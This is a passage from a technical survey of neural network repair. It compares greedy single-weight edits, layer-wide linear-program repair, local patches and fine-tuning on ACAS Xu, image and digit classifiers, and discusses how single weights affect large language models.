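The stricter rule can discard good repairs. The toy network's final-layer repair needs changes to two output weights, neither of which works alone, so the rule would discard it. In the published results, when the smaller network had to meet both specifications with the loosest minimum, changing one weight was enough for only five of its 22 weights. Those five appear in 95 of the 231 possible pairs, but the solver found repairs for 119 pairs, so at least 24 of the successful pairs consisted of two weights that had each failed alone.

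These pairs show that the missing-move problem also occurs in trained networks, at least very small ones. They don't show how often greedy repair would get stuck, because it can reach some pairs by first making a change that satisfies only part of the specification.

Exact solving has not scaled well to larger networks. Goldberger and colleagues' verifier-based method timed out on every case in *SpecRepair*'s tests.

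### Fewer weights or smaller changes

Banerjee's experiments suggest that Sotoudeh and Thakur's two aims, changing few weights and keeping the changes small, can conflict. Budgeted Gradient Descent corrects one misclassified image at a time, without using the training data. It randomly picks a few weights to update, favoring those with larger gradients. If the image is still misclassified, it adds more weights or swaps some of the chosen ones for others that reduce the error further. Once the network classifies the image correctly, the method undoes any unnecessary changes.

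The main version accounts for the curvature of the error and makes large updates to very few weights. When Banerjee restored the original network before each repair, this version corrected all 370 misclassified images for AlexNet and all 947 for the smaller network. On average, it changed about 0.00002% of AlexNet's weights and 0.02% of the smaller network's.

Budgeted Gradient Descent changed less than a hundredth as many weights in each network as a simpler method, which updates the weights with the largest gradients and adds more until the network classifies the image correctly. Yet Budgeted Gradient Descent reduced test accuracy by about 1.5 times as much on average. The results varied by more than this difference, so they don't show that the simpler method is better, but they also don't support the idea that changing fewer weights always does less damage.

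Banerjee also tried a version with smaller updates, which generally needs to change more weights. Under the same search limits, it corrected only 61% of the images for AlexNet and 96% for the smaller network. On the images that both versions and the simpler method could correct, the version with smaller updates reduced test accuracy slightly less than the other two.

The difference between large and small updates became clearer when Banerjee kept each repair and went on to the next image. With large updates, AlexNet kept most of its accuracy for the first 100 images, but its error on the training data later rose sharply. The smaller network deteriorated sooner, and the method corrected only 26% of its images. With small updates, the method corrected 67% of the images for AlexNet and 78% for the smaller network, and it preserved accuracy better than any other method in the comparison. Banerjee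 concludes that one should not reduce the number of changed weights by making each change much larger.

Greedy repair could make this trade, because it will choose a very large change to one weight if that satisfies one more constraint than a small change would. Sotoudeh and Thakur do not report the sizes of the changes in their ACAS Xu repairs. They report results for each of the three specifications separately, but none for a network with all three repairs, so the 2019 test provides no evidence on how greedy repairs accumulate.

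## Experiments that solve for a whole layer at once

By 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur had moved from changing one weight at a time to solving for all the value weights of one layer together, which is possible because the output is linear in those weights. Their new method, layer repair, still uses the frozen network and the key points. They used Gurobi, a solver built for linear programs, instead of Z3, which had been too slow for this in 2019.

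### One program for the whole layer

Let Δ be the vector of changes to the layer's weights. For each listed point v, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to those weights. The repaired output is exactly N(v) + JΔ, so a requirement Ay ≤ b becomes

A J Δ ≤ b − A N(v).

The method finds the smallest Δ that satisfies these inequalities for every point. For a region specification, it uses the key points.

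For the point specification on which greedy repair got stuck, the program for the first layer is to minimize

|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + |Δ₃| + |Δ₄|

subject to

−0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.3,

0.5Δ₂ ≤ 0.5,

−1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 1,

1.5Δ₂ − 1.5Δ₃ − Δ₄ ≤ −0.8.

Δ₁, the change to the weight into h₁, has no effect at either point. The first two inequalities keep N(0.5) within its limits, and the last two do the same for N(1.5). Absolute values are not linear, but a solver can replace each |Δᵢ| with a new variable tᵢ that must be at least Δᵢ and at least −Δᵢ. Minimizing the sum of the tᵢ then pushes each one down to |Δᵢ|.

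This program can be solved by hand. The first inequality requires Δ₂ ≥ 0.6, and the last one then requires 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≥ 1.7. Raising the weight into h₃ by one unit adds 1.5 to the left side, while raising its bias by the same amount adds only 1, so the smallest repair raises the weight and leaves the bias unchanged. The solution is Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ = 17/15, which is the repair that the greedy steps missed.

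If the inequalities have no solution, the solver proves it. Layer repair can therefore determine whether changing one layer of the frozen network is enough, which greedy repair leaves open when it stops. For point specifications, layer repair also works with curved activation functions such as tanh, because the value copy can use the tangent line at the number that the activation copy receives.

However, layer repair returns no network when no change to the layer satisfies every constraint, while greedy repair still returns one that meets more constraints than before.

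### Why the smallest total change often involves few weights

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of absolute changes. Layer repair can also minimize the ℓ∞ norm, which is the size of the largest single change. In the toy network, the smallest possible ℓ∞ norm is 0.68, which requires raising both the weight into h₃ and h₃'s bias by 0.68, in addition to the change to h₂. Once one weight has moved that far, the others can move equally far without increasing the norm, so the change tends to spread across weights. Under the ℓ1 norm, every further change adds to the total, so the solver tends to change the weights with the most effect per unit of change.

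At least one smallest ℓ1 repair changes no more weights than there are tight constraints, meaning constraints where the repaired output lies exactly at the limit. For example, suppose three weights have changed but only two constraints are tight. One can then shift all three weights together while keeping both tight outputs fixed. The total change varies at a steady rate along this shift, and that rate must be zero, since otherwise shifting in one direction would give a smaller repair. So one can keep shifting, without altering the total change, until a weight returns to its original value or a third constraint becomes tight.

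In the toy program, each output can be at only one of its two limits, so at most two constraints are tight and two changed weights are enough. The bound on the number of changed weights is of little use for large specifications. With nine possible labels, 752 images produce 6,016 inequalities, eight for each image, so the bound allows thousands of changed weights.

Nor does the ℓ1 norm always give the fewest changes. Suppose a repair must satisfy

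δ₁ + 0.4δ₃ ≥ 1 and δ₂ + 0.4δ₃ ≥ 1.

Using δ₃ alone works, but requires a change of 2.5. Setting δ₁ and δ₂ to 1 each gives a total change of 2, so the ℓ1 solution changes two weights even though changing one would be enough. Finding the fewest weights to change is the NP-hard problem that Amaldi and Kann studied.

Goldberger and colleagues compared the two norms on a digit classifier with 100 watermarks. Watermarks are secret inputs that the owner trains a network to label oddly, to recognize copies of it. For each watermark and each norm, they found the smallest change to the final layer's 1,500 weights that altered the watermark's label. In the example they plot, the ℓ1 solution changed one weight and the ℓ∞ solution changed almost all of them. The table shows the accuracy on ordinary digits after these changes, over all 100 watermarks.

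| Norm minimized | Average norm of the change | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original network) | 0 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| ℓ1 | 27.95 | 94% | 56% | 97% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.34 | 87% | 86% | 88% |

Concentrating the change did less damage on average, but in the worst case accuracy fell by 41 percentage points. This is relevant to greedy repair because, with a single input and a single rival label to overtake, a greedy step in the final layer would make a change of the same size as the ℓ1 solution. Side effects can also occur without a significant loss of accuracy. In one run, an ℓ1 change meant to remove five watermarks removed 80 of the 100.

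### Difficult photographs

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared layer repair with two kinds of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight until the network gets all the listed points right. Modified fine-tuning adjusts one layer and penalizes large changes and changes to many weights. It stops when accuracy on a held-back quarter of the points starts to fall, so it usually leaves some faults in place.

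The first experiment used SqueezeNet, cut down to nine labels. It correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary validation images, but 18.6% of 752 photographs chosen because image networks commonly misclassify them. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried to repair each of ten layers separately and measured drawdown on about 500 ordinary images. The table gives drawdown in percentage points.

| Photographs to repair | Layer repair, best layer | Layer repair, worst layer | Fine-tuning, two settings |
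|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 8.2 and 10.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 and 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 11.1 and 13.8 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 13.4 and 15.4 |

Both methods corrected every listed photograph in these runs. With all 752 photographs, layer repair succeeded in seven layers, ran out of time in one, and proved that no repair exists for the other two. Modified fine-tuning caused no drawdown but got at most 28% of the listed photographs right.

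The comparison somewhat favours layer repair, because Sotoudeh and Thakur picked the best layer using the same 500 images on which they report its drawdown. Repairing the worst layer did far more damage than fine-tuning, although that repair was also the smallest possible in its layer, so a small weight change can still do a lot of damage in the wrong place. Later layers consistently did better in the 400-photograph test, so someone repairing this network could reasonably start with those.

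The running time also depends on the choice of layer. Repairing the best layer took eight and a half minutes, compared with 82 and 153 minutes for fine-tuning. Trying all ten layers one after another took over four hours, or 86 minutes if they ran in parallel.

These photographs share no common fault, so the experiment could not test generalization.

### Digits in fog

In the second experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur used a digit classifier with 88,010 weights and biases. It correctly classified 96.5% of clear test digits but only 19.5% of foggy ones. The specification consisted of lines from clear digits to their foggy copies. Specifications of 10 to 100 lines produced 1,730 to 16,024 key points. Fine-tuning used the same number of points, drawn at random from the lines.

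Each cell below gives drawdown first and generalization second, both in percentage points. The test sets contain 10,000 clear and 10,000 foggy digits.

| Lines | Layer repair, layer 2 | Layer repair, layer 3 | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 / 30.7 | 5.7 / 32.1 | 56.0 / 4.2 | 8.3 / 27.5 |
| 25 | 1.8 / 35.5 | 5.5 / 38.3 | 36.5 / 22.4 | 3.8 / 51.0 |
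| 50 | 2.6 / 38.3 | 5.9 / 44.5 | 85.2 / −8.2 (failed) | 4.7 / 55.8 |
| 100 | 2.4 / 42.9 | 5.9 / 46.0 | 31.4 / 37.7 | 3.2 / 60.0 |

With only 10 lines, repairing layer 2 was better on both measures. With 25 or more lines, fine-tuning at the lower learning rate generalized much better than repairing either layer. It also caused less drawdown than repairing layer 3, and only one or two points more than repairing layer 2. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe fine-tuning's advantage in generalization as slight and say that it comes with more drawdown. In their results, however, the advantage is larger, and the extra drawdown appears only in the comparison with layer 2.

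At the higher learning rate, fine-tuning did serious damage, and one run left the network little more accurate than guessing. This supports their complaint that fine-tuning is sensitive to its settings. But the successful runs took at most about three seconds each, while layer repair with 100 lines took nearly 11 minutes for layer 2, enough time to try many fine-tuning settings. Layer 3 took 18 seconds.

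Only layer repair guarantees the right label at every point on every line. Each line starts at a clear digit, so the specification directly protected some clear digits. The drawdown test consisted of more clear digits, which makes the low drawdown less surprising.

### A safety property of ACAS Xu

The third experiment is closest to the greedy experiment. It used an ACAS Xu network that violated the safety property permitting either of two advisories. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose ten random two-dimensional slices containing violations and applied their stricter rule, which requires a specific one of the two advisories at each key point.

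Layer repair met this specification on all ten slices by changing the last layer. The repair took 21.2 seconds, including seven in Gurobi. The method also proved that changing any other single layer could not satisfy the stricter rule, but the proof does not cover the safety property. Because the repair changes only the last layer, it also works in an ordinary network.

The generalization test used 5,466 violations that were not in the specification, and the repaired network corrected 5,176 of them (94.69%). It also kept the right answer on all 5,466 points in the drawdown set. The network still violates the safety property on the remaining 290 points, which lie outside the ten slices that the guarantee covers.

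| Method | Violations left, of 5,466 | Correct answers lost, of 5,466 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer repair, last layer | 290 | 0 | 21.2 seconds |
| Fine-tuning | 216 | 650 | stopped after 78 minutes |
| Modified fine-tuning, either of the last two layers | 0 | under 1% | under 3 seconds |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the number of errors on its own training sample from 3 to 181. The sample may be part of the reason, since points drawn at random from the slices included only three examples of the fault. Layer repair, by contrast, used the corners of every linear region, including the faulty ones. A fairer test would have given fine-tuning the key points that failed.

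Modified fine-tuning corrected every violation in the generalization set with hardly any drawdown, but it still got between 10 and 50 points of the repair sample wrong. That may disqualify the method for an aircraft system, because the repair is meant to rule out such errors. On new inputs alone, though, this simpler method did at least as well here.

### Verifiers and changes to several layers

A year earlier, Goldberger and colleagues had attempted a stronger guarantee on ACAS Xu, that a network would satisfy a safety property throughout its five-dimensional region. They ran their repair-and-verify loop on the last layer, starting from one known violation. The first two solutions changed one weight each, and the third changed two. The team stopped the program after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third solution.

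The speed advantage that Sotoudeh and Thakur report for layer repair may therefore partly reflect a difference in tasks. The slower program was checking a five-dimensional region when it stopped, which layer repair on two-dimensional slices does not have to do. Goldberger and colleagues also assumed that ℓ1 problems could not be written as linear programs and used a verifier for them, although the extra variables tᵢ would have allowed a linear program for the final layer.

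A smaller repair may exist if several layers can change. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) presents 3M-DNN, a tool that searches for one. It cuts the network in two at a hidden layer and picks new target values for that layer. It then finds the smallest change that makes the first part produce those values, and the smallest change that makes the second part turn them into the right answer. The tool repeats this with other targets and keeps the smallest repair.

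Their example shows how changing two layers can require a smaller total change than changing one. A small network outputs 11 and −11 for a certain input, and the second output should exceed the first by 0.1. The smallest change to a single layer that achieves this has size 2.21. An early weight of 0.01 feeds a connection that multiplies its signal by 1,000, so setting that weight to zero removes most of the first output. This is a change of 0.01, and a further change of 2.1 in the output layer produces the required margin, for a total of 2.11.

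In a trained digit classifier, repairing two layers instead of only the last one made the average change only slightly smaller. Over 2,000 repairs of one input each, the average ℓ∞ change was 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with only the last layer, and average accuracy was 93.97% and 93.94%, respectively. For pairs of inputs, the average changes were 0.0459 and 0.0464. The two-layer search was allowed up to 1,000 seconds per repair, while the one-layer method usually finished within a minute. Refaeli and Katz tried a three-layer repair once and found a larger change, 0.251.

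3M-DNN can also search greedily, but it moves the target values of the hidden layer in small steps instead of changing single weights. Refaeli and Katz worried that this search would get stuck, so they also tested a tree search that explores worse targets along the way. For one input, the greedy search found an average change of 0.0133 and the tree search 0.0139, with equal accuracy. Dead ends therefore did little harm to the greedy search in this setting, but its steps differ too much from single-weight changes for this result to show how often single-weight repair gets stuck.

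Changing several layers is also harder in theory, because the unknowns multiply one another. Wurm gives an initial classification of the repair problem for ordinary networks, which asks whether some change to the weights makes the network behave correctly on every input. He places it at the second level of a hierarchy of problems about real numbers, well outside what a linear program can express. This is an upper limit on the difficulty and doesn't prove that every such repair is that hard.

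### Repairing regions without listing their corners

Tao and Thakur's 2024 method, parametric linear relaxation, repairs ordinary networks over whole regions of any dimension. It works with bounds on the outputs, so it does not need to find linear regions or corners.

Suppose an input x lies between l and u, and its weight w is unknown. The product xw is at most the larger of lw and uw. The program can express this upper bound with a new variable v and two linear inequalities, v ≥ lw and v ≥ uw. Similarly, the upper bound after a ReLU must be at least zero and at least the bound before the ReLU. In later layers the bounds already depend on unknowns, so the method avoids products of unknowns by keeping the weights there fixed and changing only the biases.

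Any solution is a valid repair, but the method can miss repairs because the bounds are wider than the true range of outputs. The toy region specification, −0.8 ≤ N(x) ≤ −0.4 on [0.5, 1.5], is an example. Let a be the new weight into h₂ and suppose h₃ stays between p and q. If we bound the two units separately, as the method does, the limits require

q − 0.5a ≤ −0.4 and p − 1.5a ≥ −0.8.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives a + q − p ≤ 0.4, so a is at most 0.4. But q cannot be negative, so the first inequality requires a to be at least 0.8. The program therefore finds no solution, although lowering the weight into h₂ to 0.8 repairs the network. It misses this repair because the separate bounds do not account for h₂ and h₃ rising together.

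Tao and Thakur also tested their method on larger problems, using 423 cases from a 2022 competition for neural network verifiers. In each case, a network violated a property. Their method repaired all 423, each within 45 seconds. Two comparison methods, which they built by putting a verifier in a loop with earlier techniques, repaired 185 and 117 cases within ten minutes each. When each network had to satisfy all its properties at once, their method repaired 62 of 66 networks, while the comparison methods repaired 45 and 48.

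*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) extends such guarantees from a network's outputs to its gradients, which researchers use to explain predictions. Tao and Thakur tested their method on image classifiers and on the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) uses a solver to prove the effects of simple edits to networks with one hidden layer, including setting a single output weight to zero. It certifies over continuous regions of inputs that an edit removes one skill and preserves another. Someone could check a greedy repair of such a network in a similar way, by listing the behaviour to preserve and using a solver to try to prove that the repair preserves it.

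### The missing comparison

None of these papers tests layer repair against greedy repair. The 2019 greedy experiments and the 2021 layer experiments both used ACAS Xu, but with different specifications and measures, so their percentages are not comparable.

A direct test would give both methods the same network, layer and key points. The three specifications from 2019 would suit this test. After each greedy step, the experimenter would record how many constraints hold, how many weights have changed and by how much. The size of the changes matters in practice. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, every edit that wrote weights of 100,000 or more failed when the network ran in 16-bit arithmetic.

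The test would need some specifications that have a full repair in the chosen layer and some that don't. When no full repair exists, layer repair returns no solution, so the fair comparison is with a linear program that minimizes the total violation. One could also take the five weights that the ℓ1 solution changes most, solve again with only those weights free to change, and compare the result with five greedy steps. This would show whether the greedy search finds better weights or any sensible choice of five does as well.

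Finally, the experiment should compare both repaired networks with the original on random inputs that vary in all five dimensions, and count every changed advisory. It should also test fine-tuning at several learning rates, with the failing key points included in the training set.

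## Damage to behaviour outside the repair

A greedy repair can make correct outputs wrong, whether or not the specification lists them. The method's count includes losses among the listed outputs, but only as part of a total.

### Losses hidden in the count

The toy network's region specification requires −0.8 ≤ N(x) ≤ −0.4 on [0.5, 1.5]. Suppose someone adds the requirement −1.1 ≤ N(2) ≤ −0.9 to keep the output at x = 2 close to its present value of −1. The unrepaired network meets two of the resulting five constraints, those at x = 0.5 and x = 2. The best single-weight step is still to lower the weight into h₂ by 0.2. This corrects the three failing key points but raises N(2) to −0.6, which breaks the new requirement. The method accepts the step because the number of satisfied constraints rises from 2 to 4, but no further single-weight step satisfies all five.

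In a larger run, the total does not show such losses. The program already evaluates every key point at each step, so it could report corrected and broken constraints separately with almost no extra computation.

If nobody lists x = 2, N(2) still rises to −0.6, but the count does not include this change. By Theorem 1, changing a weight w by δ shifts the frozen network's output at any input by δ·∂f/∂w. The shift is zero wherever the weight has no active path to the output, for example when the unit that receives it is off. For the weight into h₂, the derivative is −x when x is positive, so δ = −0.2 shifts the output by 0.2x. The shift is at most 0.3 inside the specified region, but it is 0.4 at x = 2. The new area of strong right on the faster ACAS Xu slice was also damage outside the specification.

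### Why a small weight change can have a large effect

Greedy repair prefers small changes in the hope that they have small side effects. Suppose the output at a faulty input x must move by s, and write g(x) for the derivative ∂f/∂w there. The step then needs δ = s/g(x). At another input x′, the output moves by

δ·g(x′) = s · g(x′)/g(x).

The size of δ drops out, so for a given repair, the side effect at x′ depends only on how strongly the weight acts there relative to the input under repair. In the toy network, the output at x = 1 has to rise by 0.2. The weight into h₂ acts twice as strongly at x = 2, so the output there rises by 0.4.

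The size of a weight change also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Dividing the weight into h₂ by 100 and multiplying the weight from h₂ to the output by 100 leaves the toy network's function unchanged. The same repair would then lower the weight into h₂ by 0.002 instead of 0.2, with the same side effects.

Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, give a counterexample with two inputs, two hidden units and two labels, A and B:

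u = ReLU(0.2x₁ + x₂ + 0.2), v = ReLU(0.01x₁ + x₂ − 0.11),

A = 0.5u + 2v − 0.2, B = u − v − 1.

The network gives the input (9, 0) the label B, but the correct label is A. Raising the weight 0.01 to 0.02 corrects this and breaks the label of another input:

| Input | Correct label | Scores with weight 0.01 | Scores with weight 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 0) | A | A 0.80, B 1.00 | A 0.94, B 0.93 |
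| (100, 2) | B | A 16.68, B 18.31 | A 18.68, B 17.31 |

(The example does not work with the numbers as printed. It works if one swaps two entries of the second weight matrix and reads the second input as (100, 2) instead of (100, 20), as here.)

The weight multiplies x₁, so the same change adds 0.09 to the number v receives at (9, 0) and 1 at (100, 2).

Greedy repair would not choose this change, but freezing the network does not prevent the damage. The unit v is off at (9, 0), so in the frozen network the weight has no effect there. The smallest single-weight step that works lowers the weight from x₁ to u, from 0.2 to just under 0.156. This weight also multiplies x₁, and lowering it changes the label of (100, 2) from B to A as well.

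Majd and colleagues conclude that a repair should keep both the network's original error and the weight changes small. Their method changes one layer and minimizes the squared error on a sample of the original data plus the size of the largest weight change. It treats the required outputs as hard constraints. Because the method works on an ordinary network, the solver must choose activation patterns unless the repaired layer is the final one. The method also needs original data, which may be unavailable.

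In one of their tests, a small network had learned to rotate points by 45 degrees, and the repair had to keep its outputs inside a diamond. Repairing the first layer preserved accuracy better than repairing the last. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's test on difficult photographs, repairing later layers did better, so neither end of the network is always safer to change.

### Patches that act only near the fault

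Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, make the objection more general. Limiting a repair to a few weights or one layer restricts which parts of the network change, but it does not restrict how the network's function changes. Their method, REASSURE, leaves the existing weights alone and builds its local corrections as follows:

1. Find the linear region that contains the faulty input.
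2. Use a linear program to find an affine function p(x) that brings the output into the allowed range throughout the region. Of all such functions, choose the one whose largest absolute value in the region is smallest.
3. Build a support network g(x) that equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it.
4. Add the following to the original output, where K is an upper bound on |p(x)| over the whole input range:

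ReLU(p + K·g − K) − ReLU(−p + K·g − K).

Inside the region, g is 1, so the two K terms cancel and the patch adds ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), which equals p. Where g is 0, neither ReLU has a positive input, so the patch adds nothing.

Suppose someone notices only that the toy network's output is too low above x = 1, and requires N(x) ≥ −0.8 for every x above 1, up to 2. The smallest patch is p = 0.2. The user can choose how steeply g falls, and here it falls from 1 at x = 1 to 0 at x = 0.9. Two single-weight changes also meet the requirement:

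| Version of the toy network | N(0.5) | N(0.9) | N(1.5) | N(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1 | −1 |
| Local patch | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Frozen, weight into h₂ lowered by 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.72 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Frozen, weight into h₃ raised by 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.6 |

The patch changes the outputs least. But if the output of −0.9 at x = 0.9 is also too low, only the change to the weight into h₂ corrects it. The two weight changes are equally large, so greedy repair's rule of favouring small changes does not decide between them.

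Fu and Li prove that REASSURE can always find a patch. If g falls steeply enough, the output stays exactly the same in every linear region that does not touch the patched one. Neighbouring regions that met the specification still meet it, so a later patch cannot undo an earlier one. Weight changes do not have this protection. Outputs in the neighbouring regions can still change near the border, because the guarantee there covers only the specification.

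Fu and Li compared REASSURE with layer repair on HCAS, a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs. The network should have advised strong right when another aircraft was near and approaching from the left, but in 87 linear regions it did not. They checked for side effects in the mirror-image situation, where the network was correct in 79 regions. Each cell of the table gives accuracy on the training data, followed by the share of those 79 regions that the repair broke. Accuracy before repair was 97.9%.

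| Regions repaired | REASSURE | Layer repair, first layer | Layer repair, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% / 0% | 89.6% / 4% | 71.4% / 16% |
| 20 | 98.1% / 0% | 83.1% / 8% | 70.5% / 66% |
| 50 | 98.1% / 0% | 83.8% / 8% | 70.5% / 66% |
| 87 | 97.8% / 0% | 85.6% / 0% | 70.5% / 66% |

Both methods corrected every target region. Layer repair did much more damage here than in Sotoudeh and Thakur's own ACAS Xu test, where changing the last layer lost no correct answers in the drawdown set. Low drawdown for one network and specification may therefore be weak evidence of low drawdown for another.

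The local patches do not seem to have generalized. Fu and Li also repaired a digit classifier on misread digits from its own test set. After 100 repairs, its test accuracy had risen from 98.0% to 99.0%, which is exactly the gain from correcting 100 of 10,000 digits. The gains after 10, 20 and 50 repairs also match the number of digits repaired. Any gains on other digits were either too small to show or cancelled by losses. Layer repair also corrected the 100 digits, but it lowered test accuracy to 96.1%.

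Patches also make the network larger. In HCAS, each repaired region added 66 parameters on average to a network of about 3,000, so patching more than about 45 regions adds more parameters than a second copy of the weights would. The problem is worse for images, because the size of a patch grows with the number of inputs. For an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, patches at the input would have needed roughly 500 million more.

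Fu and Li instead attached those patches to a late hidden layer, which took about 500,000 parameters. A patch there affects images that produce similar values in the hidden layer, even if their pixels differ greatly, so the guarantee of locality no longer applies to the images themselves. After 50 repairs, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 83.1% to 81.3%, while layer repair left it at 68.9%. Fu and Li suggest that patching a hidden layer may also generalize better when there are many faults to correct.

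In its favour, few-weight repair corrected faults that nobody had listed. On the faster ACAS Xu slice, the Pockets and Symmetry repairs removed more than half of the violations. A local patch could remove these violations only where the linear regions it repaired extended to the higher speed. A single slice contains more than 30,000 regions, so a fault that persists across speeds probably covers far more regions than anyone could patch.

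Changing one weight affects the output in many regions at once. This helps where the same fault recurs but can do harm where the output was already right. Local patches therefore suit isolated faults, while a weight change is more useful for systematic ones, provided someone tests its effects outside the repaired region.

### Single weights in large language models

The published tests of greedy repair stop at a network with about 13,000 weights. Changing a single weight can matter a great deal even in a language model, which has billions. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such weight in Llama-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. The researchers set it to zero and measured the model's average accuracy on seven tests and its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

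| Weights set to zero | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| one "super weight" | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

The super weight is in an early layer, where it multiplies an unusually large number and produces an even larger one. Connections that skip layers carry the result through the rest of the model. Without the super weight, the model strongly favours common words such as "the". When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the result, the model recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

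Later work confirms that super weights exist but shows that size alone does not identify them. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and perplexity rose enormously in all five. In five other models, they zeroed only the largest weights and found no effect, though those models may have super weights elsewhere.

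They also tried training only the weights ranked most important in OLMo-1B, a model with 1.3 billion weights. Accuracy on a four-choice test fell from 60.7% to about 25%, the level of guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy to 64.2%, although they ran this comparison only once.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, rank weights by the product

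−θ · ∂ℓ/∂θ,

where θ is the weight and ℓ is the model's loss. This measures how strongly the loss responds when the weight changes by a small percentage. In LLaMA3.2-3B, setting about 1,500 of the highest- or lowest-scoring weights to zero, roughly one in two million, brought performance close to zero on most of the tests. Selecting weights by size alone or gradient alone did less damage. Most of the selected weights were in the last layers, whereas Yu and colleagues found super weights in early ones, so avoiding one end of the model would not avoid every sensitive weight.

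These experiments remove weights or train them by gradient descent, and do not involve choosing the best change for a list of constraints. They show how much damage one or a few weights can do, but not how often greedy repair would cause it. Greedy repair's preference for small changes offers no protection, because an influential weight often needs the smallest change to correct an output. A specification that also covered plenty of ordinary behaviour would offer some protection, because a very damaging change would break more constraints than it fixed.

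The mathematics does not carry over directly to models such as Llama either. Theorem 1 and the corner theorem depend on freezing a piecewise-linear network, but these models use curved activation functions and multiply internal values together. A weight change then no longer has an exactly linear effect, so the sweep is not guaranteed to find the best δ.

An informal experiment on OLMo-1B comes closer to repair. An independent researcher deleted one super weight, which raised perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884. The researcher then trained a correction to the matrix row that had contained the weight, using the intact model's outputs as the target, and perplexity fell to 25.2. Restoring the deleted weight would have repaired the model perfectly, but training spread the correction over many weights in the row, and keeping only the 16 largest changes made the result much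 worse. This was a single small experiment, but it shows that training can arrive at a repair with many changes even when changing one weight would be enough.

### Protecting behaviour that already works

The simplest safeguard is to list good behaviour in the specification and forbid any step that breaks it. The program can search only the values of δ that lie in the interval of every protected key point, and then count only the failing constraints. This adds little computation, and δ = 0 is always permitted.

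But strict protection can leave greedy repair with no useful step. With N(2) protected as before, the weight into h₂ may change by at most 0.05, which corrects nothing. No other single weight helps, so the method stops before its first step. Changing three first-layer weights together does work. Lowering the weight into h₂ by 0.2, lowering the weight into h₃ by 0.4 and raising the bias of h₃ by 0.5 makes the frozen network meet the whole region specification, with N(2) at −0.9. The total weight change is larger, at 1.1 instead of 0.2, but the output at x = 2 moves by only 0.1 instead of 0.4.

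Sotoudeh and Thakur left avoiding new faults to future work. For ACAS Xu, one could protect slices at several other speeds. Finding the regions in each slice is quick, but the extra key points slow every later step. The specification would still not cover the speeds in between.

### Testing after each step

Tests on inputs that the repair did not use should count the answers that went from right to wrong, since drawdown alone can hide these losses. Testing after every step shows which change did the damage and also detects damage that builds up slowly, as it did in Banerjee's experiments with AlexNet.

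For ACAS Xu, such tests require little computation, since running 10,000 inputs through the network takes about 130 million multiplications. If none of 10,000 random inputs gets a different advisory after the repair, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of all such inputs do. This is reassuring only if the sample resembles real encounters between planes. Even then, the test could miss a small faulty region, which could matter a great deal in a collision-avoidance system.

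A program can compare the original and repaired versions of a frozen network exactly on a two-dimensional slice, instead of sampling points at random. Both versions have the same linear regions and are affine within each one. Their difference is therefore affine too, so its largest value in each region is at a corner. The program can find the largest change in any score on the slice by checking the corners, and it can draw the exact areas where the advice changed. One could repeat this for slices at many speeds and inspect only those where something changed.

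### Limiting the effect of a change

A limit on δ has little meaning, because rescaling the network can make δ a hundred times smaller for the same repair. A limit on the output shift, |δ·∂f/∂w|, avoids this problem. If no output of the toy network may move by more than 0.3 for any x from −1 to 2, the weight into h₂ may change by at most 0.15. This rules out the one-weight repair of the region specification, which needs a change of 0.2.

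A verifier can extend this kind of limit to all five input dimensions. Suppose a repair changes one weight in the final layer by δ, and the verifier proves that the hidden unit feeding that weight never exceeds H. Then only one score changes, by at most |δ|·H. The advice cannot change wherever the winning score leads by more than this. The remaining inputs need further checks.

A verifier can also check safety properties directly, but only those that someone has written down. This is easiest after a final-layer repair, which leaves an ordinary network. After a repair in an earlier layer, the frozen network can have jumps, which a verifier built for ordinary ReLU networks may not handle.

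Some limits are hard to find even with gradual testing. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) studies how a language model's text changes as researchers push the output of a single neuron by increasing amounts. The text became repetitive quite suddenly once the push passed a threshold. In five Qwen and Llama models, the average threshold was 1.37 to 1.65 times a value predicted from the model's weights and one run of the model, but in Gemma-3 it was only 0.31 times that value. The experiment suggests that in such models, a series of harmless small changes is poor evidence that the next one will be harmless. It did not change weights, however, so it does not give a safe range for δ.

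### Undoing a bad step

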